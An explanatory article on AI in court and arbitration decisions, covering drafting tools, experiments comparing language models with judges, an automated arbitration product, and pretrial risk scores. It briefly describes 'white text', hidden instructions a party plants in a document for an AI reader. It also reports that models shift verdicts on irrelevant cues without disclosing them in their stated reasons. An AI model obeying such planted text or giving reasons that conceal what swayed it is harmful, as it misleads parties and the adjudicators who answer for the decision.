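# AI assistance in court and arbitration decisions, and how human responsibility is kept

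## What judges and arbitrators do, and where AI can help

Courts and arbitral institutions have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to organise case files, search the law, summarise evidence and draft decisions. The adjudicator, the person who decides the case, remains answerable for the result. An adjudicator is either a judge, who holds public office, or an arbitrator. In arbitration, the parties agree to accept the ruling of a private arbitrator. This binding ruling is called an award, and courts normally enforce it.

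Many judges have tried AI, though few rely on it. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) wrote to a random sample of 502 US federal judges and received 112 replies, which they report in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. About 38% of those who replied used no AI in their work. According to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026), 22.4% used it weekly or daily. Nearly four in five never answered, so the figures for all federal judges could be quite different.

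Courts want help mainly because they are short of people and time. When Thomson Reuters (2025) surveyed US state, county and municipal courts, 68% reported staff shortages, and 48% of court professionals said they did not have enough time to get their work done. They predicted that AI would save them up to nine hours a week within five years, though only 17% said their court was using generative AI at the time. In England, the Ministry of Justice plans to test AI that analyses case material, researches the law and identifies criminal cases that are ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News (*England*). Two other trials of AI assistance are set in Los Angeles, where caseloads are heavy, and Pakistan, where there is a backlog.

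### One unpaid invoice, in court and in arbitration

Suppose a building firm in England refits a café's kitchen and sends a final invoice for £8,000. The café refuses to pay. Its owner says that the floor tiles cracked because the builder laid them badly, and that the builder never fitted an extractor fan. The builder answers that the café insisted on thin tiles and that the price never included a fan.

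The builder can sue online. The government's guide *Make a court claim for money* puts the fee for a claim of this size at £455, with more to pay if there is a hearing. Because the claim is for £10,000 or less and the café disputes it, both sides must first attend a free telephone mediation of up to an hour, in which a neutral person tries to help them settle. If they don't settle, the claim goes to a judge, usually a district judge, who has seven tasks.

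The first task is organising the file. Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 27A* lists what a court usually needs in a building dispute: the contract, photographs, plans, a list of the faulty work, invoices, and estimates for putting it right. Under Ministry of Justice's *Part 27*, the rules for small claims, each side normally hands over its documents at least 14 days before the hearing. The judge then has to find the law, here the rules on what a customer owes for defective or unfinished work. Next, the judge has to establish the facts, including whether the builder or the café owner is right about the tiles. The hearing is informal, the strict rules of evidence do not apply, and the judge may question both of them before anyone else does.

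Applying the law to those facts means asking, for instance, whether the contract price covered the fan. Choosing the outcome means picking a figure, which might be £8,000, nothing, or £6,500 after a deduction for repairs. The judge must also give reasons, which can be short, and most judges give them aloud at the end of the hearing. Finally, the judge formally issues the decision as the court's own. An arbitrator does this by signing it. *Guide to Reason Writing in Tribunals* (Cooper, 2016) describes a standard order of work, from identifying the issues to giving reasons. The order matters because a judge who does not yet know that the fan is in dispute will not know which emails to look for.

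If the builder and the café have agreed to arbitrate, either in their contract or after the dispute arose, the same dispute can go to the *Business Arbitration Scheme*, which the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) runs for claims between £5,000 and £100,000. Each side pays £1,250 plus tax. Ciarb's local branch appoints one arbitrator, who has the same seven tasks but less to read, because each side's statements may not exceed 5,000 words in total. A half-day hearing costs each party another £500. The arbitrator must issue a written award, with reasons, signed and dated, within 89 days of appointment. The award is final, and the builder can enforce it like a court judgment.

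Cases that an adjudicator can decide entirely from documents are the easiest to process with software. In arbitration, the parties can choose that format. In the small claims court, all parties must currently agree to it, but Local Government Lawyer's *CPR Committee consults on allowing judges to decide small claims* reports a proposal, following a pilot in five court centres, to let judges decide cases this way without the parties' consent.

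### Where the authority comes from

The café does not choose its judge and can be sued without its consent. The judge's power comes from public office and is subject to public checks. The judge must explain the decision, and a party who thinks the judge made a mistake has 21 days to appeal.

An arbitrator has power over the café only because the café agreed to it. The *Arbitration Act 1996*, which governs arbitrations in England and Wales, starts from the principle that parties "should be free to agree how their disputes are resolved", subject to safeguards in the public interest. They can agree on the number of arbitrators and how to appoint them, and can jointly dismiss one. Courts should not intervene except where the Act provides for it. For example, section 68, reproduced in Lexmea's *English Arbitration Act 1996*, lets a party challenge an award for a serious irregularity that has caused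 or will cause substantial injustice. UNCITRAL (1985), the United Nations trade law commission, wrote a model law for countries to adopt that also limits challenges. It has a closed list of grounds on which a court may set aside (cancel) an award, which US lawyers call "vacating" it. It entitles each party to equal treatment and a full opportunity to present its case.

So the café can appeal if a district judge misreads the contract about the fan, but it will usually have to live with an arbitrator's misreading. Parties to an arbitration can agree to a process that relies heavily on software, which a defendant in court has had no chance to do. But an error that the arbitrator misses is more likely to stand than one that a judge misses. How much of the work an adjudicator may lawfully hand over (delegation) also differs between courts and arbitration.

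### Language models and their errors

Most of the new tools use a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read and write language. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), the official guidance for judges in England and Wales, explains that such a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word. A public chatbot asked about building contracts therefore composes a likely answer rather than looking one up in an authoritative database. The guidance also warns that the chatbot's view of the law often leans towards American and historic law.

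The likely answer is sometimes a hallucination, which is invented content that a model presents as fact, such as a court case that never happened. The guidance also uses the word for misleading statements of law and factual errors, which can be harder to catch than an invented case. A judge can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to notice that its holding is slightly misstated.

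Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual remedy. Software searches a chosen set of documents for passages relevant to a question, then gives the model the question and those passages to answer from. If a judge asked whether the café complained about the tiles before the invoice arrived, the system would find the relevant emails and write an answer with links to each. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes* describes judges who build a small version for themselves by uploading procedural rules and instructing the tool to answer only from those, cite its sources and indicate uncertainty. The method reduces hallucination, but errors are still possible because the search can miss an important email and the model can misread the emails it gets. The English guidance also warns of "white text", instructions that a party hides in a document so that a computer reads them but a person does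 not.

Institutions usually respond to these worries by keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person reviews the AI's output before it takes effect. In the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties submit their evidence and check the software's summaries of it, the software drafts an award, and a human arbitrator revises and issues it. This arrangement guarantees that a person acts last, but not that the person reads the draft closely.

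### Six levels of involvement

AI can enter the builder's case at six levels.

| Level | What the software does | What the adjudicator still does |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical work | Sorts and dates the documents; flags that the café has filed no repair estimate | Decides whether the gap matters |
| Search | Finds the messages about the fan and past cases on defective work | Reads them, and thinks about what the search may have missed |
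| Summary | Condenses months of emails into a page | Checks the page against the emails; decides whom to believe |
| Recommendation | Proposes that the café pay £6,500, with grounds | Forms a view of the case, then accepts the proposal or departs from it (an override) |
| Drafting | Writes the full judgment or award | Tests every finding, rewrites where needed, signs |
| Decision | Fixes the sum, which binds the parties without anyone's approval | Nothing beforehand; at most hears a complaint later |

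The risk does not rise steadily from the top row to the bottom. A judge can see a recommendation and challenge it, but if a summary leaves out the café's one early complaint about the tiles, the judge may never learn of it.

An American trial judge has tested three of these levels on a real case. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) describes a challenge to a Texas election law with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. The court's filing system offered only keyword search, and many documents could not be searched at all. With Merlin, a commercial tool, the judge's staff quickly found key testimony. To test summary, Rodriguez compared Merlin's account of the procedure for voting from a car at the kerb with an intern's. Merlin answered within seconds and drew on several witnesses, with links to the transcript. The intern, who had been assigned only one witness, wrote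 a more focused summary, which Rodriguez thought was better suited to inclusion in an opinion.

Drafting went worse at first. After publishing the real ruling, Rodriguez asked Merlin, which was running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for findings and conclusions on one of the free-speech claims. Only two or three of the 12 pages it produced were relevant. Others covered different parts of the law and parties who were no longer in the case. Rodriguez then asked for facts only, naming the parties and spelling out the issues, and got ten pages of specific and accurate examples. To write that request, though, the judge already had to know which issues would decide the case. This test involved one judge, one case and a model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the poor first draft is weak evidence about what current tools can do, but the need for a well-informed request seems more likely to last.

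Rodriguez also suspected that the tool had adopted the plaintiffs' legal standard, which was the right one, only because they had filed more briefs. In the café's case, the same bias would favour whichever side sent more emails.

Judges use AI less for the tasks towards the bottom of the table. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 30% of the judges surveyed had used AI for legal research, 15.5% for document review and 7.3% for summaries. Only 1.8% had used it to draft orders or opinions for filing, while 4.5% had used it to "inform decisions" and 1.8%, or about two judges, to "make decisions". The English guidance advises against the most common use, legal research. It describes AI tools as a poor way to find new information that a judge cannot verify, and lists summarising among the potentially useful tasks. Different tools may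 explain part of the disagreement, because the guidance mainly addresses public chatbots and some American judges use products that search a legal database.

Recommendation, drafting and decision are also hard to keep apart in practice. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), parties consent to having the software make "a preliminary decision" and write a draft award, which a human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite. The association's *AI Arbitration Explained* maintains that the human still analyses the case and applies judgment. The software is then a drafting tool, but if the arbitrator approves every draft unread, the software is making the decision, whatever the rules call it. An arbitrator may also read the draft but accept it without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

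### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose the software mistakes the builder's first quotation for the final contract, treats the fan as included in the price, and deducts £1,500 from the invoice. The adjudicator signs the decision. Calling the adjudicator "responsible" could then mean any of three things.

It could mean that the adjudicator made the decision by weighing the evidence and choosing the figure. The English guidance requires this of judges, who "must always read the underlying documents". The 13 American judges interviewed for the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* were all early adopters of the technology, and they too all said that judges must remain "the deciders".

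Or it could mean that the adjudicator can explain the decision. English judges owe a general duty to give reasons. One appeal judgment, quoted in 33 Bedford Row's *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, calls this duty "a function of due process, and therefore of justice". In Cooper's order of work, the reasons come last and set out thinking the tribunal has already done, but an AI draft supplies them before the adjudicator has done that thinking. The builder would receive fluent paragraphs about the fan that might not reflect anyone's reasons for the decision.

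The remaining sense of responsibility is bearing the consequences of error, and adjudicators and their institutions bear less of these than the word suggests. Ciarb accepts no liability for what an arbitrator it has appointed does in that role. The American Arbitration Association has parties agree that neither it nor the human arbitrator can be held liable for any act or omission connected with the case. Rodriguez points out that a judge who relies on bad AI output risks a damaged reputation and more reversals on appeal. The builder loses the £1,500 unless a court corrects the mistake.

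Courts and arbitral bodies say that AI does not change an adjudicator's final responsibility. This duty combines the first two senses, so adjudicators must make the decision personally and answer for its content, whatever tools they use. If software decided the builder's claim outright, an institution could still publish reasons and compensate for mistakes, but no person would have made the decision.

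## Should AI decide cases in place of a person?

The argument for replacing adjudicators with AI is that judges are scarce and expensive, they take one case at a time, and some go easier on a party they like. Software could decide a case within minutes at little cost, and its supporters hope it would treat like cases alike. If it also applied the law as accurately as a judge, the builder and the café would get a quicker, cheaper ruling that was no worse.

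Estonia has not switched to AI judges, though people often cite it as a country that has. In 2019, the magazine Wired reported that Estonia's justice ministry wanted a "robot judge" for contract disputes worth less than €7,000. In 2022, the ministry denied that any such project existed. It was looking for ways to automate procedural steps, such as payment orders for debts.

England lets software make one kind of court order. When a defendant in an online money claim admits the debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, as Meliniotis (2026) explains in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*. A party who dislikes the result can ask a judge to reconsider it. So if the café admitted it owed the £8,000, the algorithm could set its monthly payments. But the café says the builder laid the tiles badly, and somebody has to decide whether that is true.

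### The same cases, given to judges and to models

Two experiments provide the best evidence that a model could apply the law in a contested case. Both reuse materials that other researchers wrote for US federal judges, so the models' answers can be compared directly with the judges' answers.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 federal judges had already decided for an earlier study. The defendant had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting the atrocities. He argued that the prosecution should have had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

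The earlier researchers had varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was, with two options for each (a 2×2 design). The file contained either a past ruling that such proof was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, or a past ruling that it was necessary, which favoured overturning it. The defendant either regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

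Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each of the four versions 25 times. When precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. Overall, the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, and precedent made no statistically significant difference to their decisions. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy. Its written reasons also matched its verdict in every run. The judges had an hour for the task, and three of them gave reasons that supported the opposite verdict from the one they reached.

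GPT-4o followed precedent less closely than this contrast suggests. It upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when precedent supported doing so, and in roughly three-quarters when precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran suspect the model was biased towards agreeing with the lower court. The precedents were persuasive, not binding, so upholding the conviction against them was not clearly an error.

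*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports the second experiment, which used the newer GPT-5 and a more ordinary case. A woman is badly injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law does not. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

This time three things varied (2×2×2), which made eight versions:

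- **The court.** A court in Wyoming had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota had to follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took this to mean the state where both people lived.
- **The place.** The accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
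- **Sympathy.** Either the injured woman or the driver came across as the more deserving person.

Sixty-one federal judges had each decided one version, and 52% of them reached the result the designers counted as correct, about the rate expected by chance. GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges' decisions or on GPT-5's.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Older models did worse, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92%, GPT-4o at 90% and GPT-4.1 at 50%. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the parties' home state every time, which was right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming. Today's models are stronger than any of these, so the objection that a model cannot apply a legal rule to settled facts is no longer a good one.

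In both experiments, though, the facts were settled. The war crimes file included a statement of agreed facts, and in the car case an earlier judge had already made the findings. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-5 had to work out who was telling the truth, which is most of what the builder and the café disagree about. The judges in the car case also had only 50 minutes, without help from a clerk or colleagues, so 52% probably understates how well they do in court.

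### Whether the judges were wrong

All departures from the designers' answer count as errors in the 52% figure. Posner and Saran use this definition to keep the comparison simple, but they then doubt that every departure is an error.

Part of Posner and Saran's doubt concerns the law itself. Under the South Dakota standard, a court considers where the injury and the careless driving happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. One judge who chose Kansas law noted that the parties had rented the car and crashed in Kansas, and that the woman was treated there. The judge thought the parties' shared home in Nebraska was trivial by comparison. Posner and Saran are not sure that this was a mistake. If it wasn't, the gap between the judges and GPT-5 is smaller than it looks.

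It would not disappear, because some judges also departed from Wyoming's fixed rule. In the version where that rule cut the damages of a sympathetic plaintiff, two-thirds of the judges refused to apply it. That fraction is rough, because each version went to only seven or eight judges on average, but it fits the wider results. Across the experiment, 31% of the judges applied the Kansas cap, although the law required it in 46% of their cases. They fell short by 8 percentage points under the fixed rule and by 17 under the looser standard. Many judges seem to have thought it unjust to leave a disfigured woman with a third of her compensation, and to have used whatever discretion the law gave them to avoid doing so.

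Legal scholars have argued about this for a century. Formalists think a judge should apply the rule even when the result is harsh. Realists reply that judges have always bent rules to avoid bad results, and that the public accepts the law partly because they do. A formalist would therefore consider GPT-5 the better judge, while a realist would find its perfect score worrying. Suppose the café's contract required complaints in writing, but the owner phoned to complain about the tiles on the day they cracked. A strict decision-maker would ignore the call, but many judges would look for a legal way to count it.

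In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals. It decided the war crimes appeal much as 91 law students had in another study, so they reason that it could be a better judge only if the students were too. This inference is weak because the experiment cannot show whether experience taught the judges when a rule should give way or only taught them to trust their feelings about a defendant.

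Another problem with the realist defence is that judges may not disclose the considerations that influence them. None of the judges in the war crimes study mentioned sympathy in their reasons, and most opinions in the car case did not mention the cap's effect on the injured woman. A party cannot argue against a consideration the judge does not disclose. If damages caps are unjust, it would be better for judges to say so, or for legislatures to repeal them, than for compensation to depend on which judge hears the case.

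Posner and Saran propose that software might decide small disputes that depend on applying rules mechanically, with human judges able to review the result. England's instalment orders already work this way.

### The verdict depends on the model

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with each other in every version of the car case, but two strong models did not always agree on real consumer complaints. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test on 99 complaints from customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, about matters such as unauthorised withdrawals and disputed charges. Lemon sends some complaints to Kleros, an online platform where randomly selected members of the public decide them as jurors. Each model received the same instructions and decision rules as the human jurors. The article's three authors all hold posts at Kleros,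 and one founded and runs it.

| Model | Found for the consumer | Found for the company |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

Opus 4.8 agreed with its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in 88 of the 99 cases, and ten of the eleven changes favoured the company, Lemon. The human jurors' results were closer to those of Opus 4.7. In one of the ten cases, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had not been used since 2022, and Lemon had no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong sign of fraud and found for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim and had not done so.

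Nobody knows the right answer in these 99 cases, so the test cannot show which model judged best. The article also does not report how often a single version gives different answers when given the same file twice. Human adjudicators disagree too, as the 61 judges did. But a company could try out a model on a hundred old complaints and then write it into its contracts with every customer, which it cannot do with a judge. An update could later change the model's results without either side's agreement.

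The authors suggest borrowing safeguards that arbitration already has: lists of approved models, disclosure of the version used, a right to object to it, and panels of several models instead of one. They have an interest in the last idea, because Kleros's business is deciding disputes by panel. A panel works only if the models lean in different directions. The two versions of Claude agreed on four wins for the consumer, and ChatGPT's vote could have added no more than three. A majority vote among the three would therefore have given consumers at most seven wins, half as many as Opus 4.7 alone.

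Models also respond to things that should not matter, such as the order of evidence. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases and asked them to rate the likelihood of guilt from 1 to 10. Each case had a block of incriminating evidence and a block of evidence pointing to innocence, and the researchers swapped their order. In an earlier study of 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, ratings of guilt rose when the incriminating block came last. Both models showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in GPT-5.2. Across 720 trials for each model and set of instructions, telling the model to reason like a legal expert or to deliberate carefully did not reliably remove this tendency.

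Making a defendant sympathetic can also change an AI model's verdict. When Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes appeal with other models, eight combinations of model and setting could process the whole file. Sympathy affected the verdict in four of them, and in one of those it worked against the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o had missed the sympathetic cues because it received summaries of the longest documents. But they also report that the cues were in the agreed facts and the parties' arguments, which GPT-4o received in full, so some other difference between the models is probably responsible.

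A smaller test, with ten runs per question, found that an employer's reputation also affected awards. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) gave five models a discrimination claim against an employer and changed only how prestigious the employer was. The prestigious employer had to pay about 1.6 to 3 times as much, depending on the model. Earlier research on people found a ratio of about 3, so most of the models were less biased than people on this point. The models were also erratic, with Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the exercise ranging from $20 million to $325 million.

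A model's stated reasons may not reveal what influenced its decision. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) covers models that compare pairs of texts, outside the law. The models often changed their verdicts in response to superficial cues, such as a text's supposed source, without mentioning them. A losing party given such reasons is no better off than one whose judge kept silent about sympathy.

Software does have the advantage that it can judge the same case twice. A judge who has read the incriminating evidence last cannot forget it and start again, but a court could run a model with the evidence in both orders and refer the case to a person if the answers differ. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark for judicial tasks, tests for other biases in the same way. It pairs a real decision with a copy in which only a detail such as the person's gender or nationality differs, and pairs a neutral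 instruction with one that hints at the desired result. The model fails if its judgment changes within a pair.

### A plan for arbitration without arbitrators

One company has proposed letting AI decide cases anyway. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) present Arbitrus, a system designed to run an arbitration from the first filing to the award. They write that it "performs just as well as human arbitrators" and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. Gandall and McLaren are the chief executive and chief technology officer of Fortuna Arbitration, which owns Arbitrus.

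The parties submit their arguments and evidence online, answer written questions, and receive a ruling within three days. Several statistical models in the system first vote on who should win, and the more accurate ones get more weight. A language model then searches past cases for support and writes reasons for the result, which the system has already reached without them.

To test Arbitrus, the company used AI to write both sides' arguments in 100 invented disputes. People who graded the rulings found no invented material, none that failed to resolve the dispute, and two that cited irrelevant law. The respondent won 66 of the disputes. The results show that Arbitrus could produce complete rulings that cite real cases. But no human arbitrator decided the same disputes, and the graders did not assess whether the right side had won, so the test doesn't show that Arbitrus matches human arbitrators.

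The graders passed one of the published rulings on all three measures even though it misapplied the case it relied on, which shows how easy the measures were to pass. The dispute was much like the builder's. A contractor claimed $180,000 from a developer, who replied that the work was late and substandard. The ruling relied on a Louisiana appeal. By the ruling's own summary, the appeal court had held that a genuine dispute about the quality of building work could justify withholding payment, and had called for further proceedings. The ruling nevertheless treated the genuine dispute here as a reason for the contractor to win. An unresolved argument about workmanship is a reason to look at more evidence, and a developer who lost on that ground would be right to feel cheated.

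The test dates from early 2025, and a current model would very probably reason better. A convincing test would give the same files to the system and to experienced arbitrators, then ask other arbitrators to compare the rulings without knowing who or what wrote them.

Arbitrus was also less automatic than its sales pitch implied. A person confirmed any ruling that ended a case early, checked the sum awarded, and reviewed the first few cases for each new client. A losing party also had a limited right to appeal to a human. The company planned to phase out the reviews and the appeal as the system proved reliable.

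The savings depend on the size of the dispute. For claims under $75,000, Gandall and colleagues estimate that an efficient human arbitrator would cost $10,500 and say Arbitrus could do the work for half that. Together, the builder and the café would pay even less for Ciarb's human arbitrator if they went without a hearing.

Gandall and colleagues are more persuasive on neutrality. A human arbitrator knows that a company which keeps losing may take its business elsewhere. Software owns no shares in either party and doesn't need another appointment, and if someone programmed it to favour the company, the code would show it. But in the Kleros test, Lemon's share of wins rose from 86% to 95% between two versions of Claude without anyone writing a rule in its favour. A company could get the same advantage by choosing its version carefully, and the code would show no sign of bias.

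That worry is weaker when two businesses of similar strength choose the system together. They may reasonably prefer a fast, cheap ruling to a careful one a year later, and if they dislike how the system reads a clause, they can rewrite it. Consumers rarely have that power. Gandall and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that under Arbitrus "you just lose faster and more transparently".

### Whether a decision needs a human author

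Better models and tests could answer most of these criticisms, but not an argument Meliniotis makes about construction disputes in England. Meliniotis accepts that software may become more accurate and consistent than most human adjudicators, and argues that the law should still not let it decide cases.

Meliniotis bases the argument on three ideas about what deciding a dispute involves. The first is Aristotle's practical wisdom, the ability to see which facts matter in a messy situation. The second, from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that judges must be able to say sincerely that a ruling is their best view of what the law requires. The third, from Jürgen Habermas, is that the state may force someone to pay only after a process in which people give reasons and answer each other's. Meliniotis concludes that the state should enforce a decision only if a person takes responsibility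 for it and can answer for it, and if courts can supervise how that person reached it. Software cannot take that responsibility, however good its answers are.

An obvious objection is that human judges often fall short of this ideal, hiding their real reasons or inventing them afterwards. Meliniotis replies that the argument does not need judges to be wise or candid, only to be people who can disclose a conflict of interest, take criticism and change how they behave. Prejudices also differ between judges, whereas a popular model would repeat the same leaning in every case it decided. The Kleros results support this last point.

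Supporters of replacement still have a good argument. Meliniotis accepts that parties can agree to an award with no reasons, so it is not obvious why they cannot also agree to one with no human author. The author's responsibility may matter little to them, since arbitrators are largely immune from being sued. A builder who is owed £8,000 might well prefer a correct decision for which nobody is responsible to a mistaken one signed by an arbitrator.

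Meliniotis would let the parties ask software for an opinion and then settle on those terms, but would not let them bind themselves in advance to its output. Meliniotis thinks an English court would probably refuse to enforce such an output, but that doesn't settle whether the arrangement wrongs anyone. The argument against letting software decide is most convincing in court, where a party doesn't choose its judge and the state compels it to obey, and weaker when two businesses understood the bargain and wanted it.

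Meliniotis thinks that the greater danger comes from adjudicators who use AI as an assistant. An arbitrator with hundreds of pages to read and little time may start with a software summary. The arbitrator's first impression of which delays and letters matter then comes from the summary, and it is hard to change. If the summaries keep seeming plausible, the arbitrator has less and less reason to go back to the documents, and slowly moves from writing the decision to editing it, and then to merely issuing it. By that stage the profession will struggle to explain why a decision needs a human signature, because it will have redefined judging as something that software can do.

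Meliniotis would therefore allow AI to do clerical work and, at most, to help word a conclusion that the adjudicator has already reached. On this view, AI should not summarise the parties' arguments, identify the issues, weigh evidence or draft the substance of the reasons. These limits would rule out the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator and the summaries of trial testimony that Rodriguez tried out in Texas.

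Meliniotis's rule against models weighing evidence is probably too strict. Judges have always come to cases through other people's framing. Lawyers choose which facts to stress, and clerks and interns condense the file, as Rodriguez's intern did. A judge's authorship of a decision depends on going back to the documents, forming a view and being able to defend the result without the draft. A judge might first decide who is right about the café's tiles, then ask a model for the best case against that conclusion. The model would be weighing evidence, but the judge would have thought harder about the case.

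A ban would have drawbacks too, since an arbitrator short of time may skim the file instead of reading it properly. Meliniotis's account of how people shift from author to publisher is psychologically plausible, but it includes no measurements of what adjudicators do when given a draft.

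## Risk scores for bail and sentencing

Some American courts gave judges risk scores long before anyone offered them AI drafts, and researchers have measured how judges use the scores. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges consult it when deciding whether to jail someone before trial or how long a sentence should be, and parole boards use similar tools. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Most of these tools use older statistical methods, not the machine learning behind language models.

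### From a criminal record to a number

The Public Safety Assessment is a widely known tool. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court officer called a commissioner sees each arrested person soon after the arrest. The commissioner either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or sets cash bail, which the person must deposit to leave jail.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a risk assessment that uses nine factors covering age and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A second formula combines these with local policy and resources to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

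*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes how a similar tool in a large mid-Atlantic city calculates its scores. The tool adds up points for facts in a person's record, to a maximum of 73 for the risk of missing court and 30 for the risk of a new crime, and converts each total to a score from 1 to 6. The judge gets a report with both scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. The report also includes details the formula doesn't use, such as the person's address and a full description of the charges. A defendant who scores 5 for missing court and 4 for a new crime is recommended for release with in-person check-ins. Anyone who scores 6 for a new crime is recommended for detention, whatever their other score.

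The recommendation therefore contains a policy choice as well as a prediction. Data can show how often people with a score of 6 get arrested again, but somebody has to decide how much risk justifies jail.

### Why a good score may not help a judge

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write Y for what a defendant will do if released. The tool predicts Y from recorded facts X, such as age and past convictions, so its prediction is f(X). A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information the tool lacks and ε is noise, which affects the judge but has little or nothing to do with the risk.

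Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old for theft, and he has missed court once before. His age, the charge and the missed date belong to X. His mother's promise in the courtroom to drive him to the next hearing belongs to U. His slouching or the judge's tiredness would be part of ε. The judge's decision is D<sub>H</sub> without the tool's advice and D<sub>H+M</sub> with it.

Researchers can ask whether f(X) is close to Y, whether it is closer than the judge's own prediction, and whether D<sub>H+M</sub> is better than D<sub>H</sub>. A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next. A tool might predict fairly well but less accurately than a judge who heard from the mother. It might also predict better than judges but not improve their decisions, because they ignore it or overrule it when it is right.

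### How well the scores predict

Counting correct predictions is a poor test of a risk score. If only 5% of defendants commit another crime, a tool that predicts "no new crime" for everybody is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the defendants who reoffend.

Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. The AUC is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later missed court than to a randomly chosen person who did not, counting a tie as half. A coin flip would get 0.5 and a perfect tool would get 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with values from 0.64 to 0.73, so these tools rank roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of such pairs correctly, which is better than guessing but leaves many mistakes.

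The AUC measures only how well a score ranks people by risk. It does not show whether people with a predicted risk of 10% reoffend about 10% of the time, and few studies check this. Many studies also use arrests or convictions to measure reoffending, although police never learn of many crimes and look harder for them in some places than in others.

Whether a risk score is fair to different groups depends on how fairness is defined. A review of 11 studies found that pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, though three of the studies found worse predictions for defendants of colour. Suppose a "high risk" label means the same chance of rearrest in two groups, but one group has a higher rearrest rate overall. Except in unusual circumstances, any formula that meets this condition must make some kinds of mistake more often in one group than in the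 other.

### The people judges never release

Comparing a tool with a judge is harder, because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective-label problem, since the judge's decisions determine which outcomes get into the data.

Suppose ten defendants have the same risk score. The judge releases six, one of whom misses court, and jails the other four. The tool would have released all ten. If the four are like the six, one or two of the ten would miss court. But if the judge jailed those four because each had talked about leaving the state, as many as five of the ten might miss court. The court's records don't show what the four would have done if released, so the tool's failure rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that all methods for filling in such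 gaps depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

The uncertainty can be just as wide with real data. When Angelova and colleagues assumed that every jailed defendant would have behaved well if released, and then that every one would have behaved badly, the share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0% to 98%.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, narrowed the range by using differences in leniency between judges. Cases in their data went to judges at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how some of those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried various assumptions.

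They then simulated release decisions by a machine-learning model. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. The model could also have reduced racial disparities in jailing.

The model did better partly because it was more consistent than the judges. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They tended to release risky people facing minor charges and to be too strict with safer people facing serious ones. Even a second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it had learned their usual rules without their day-to-day lapses.

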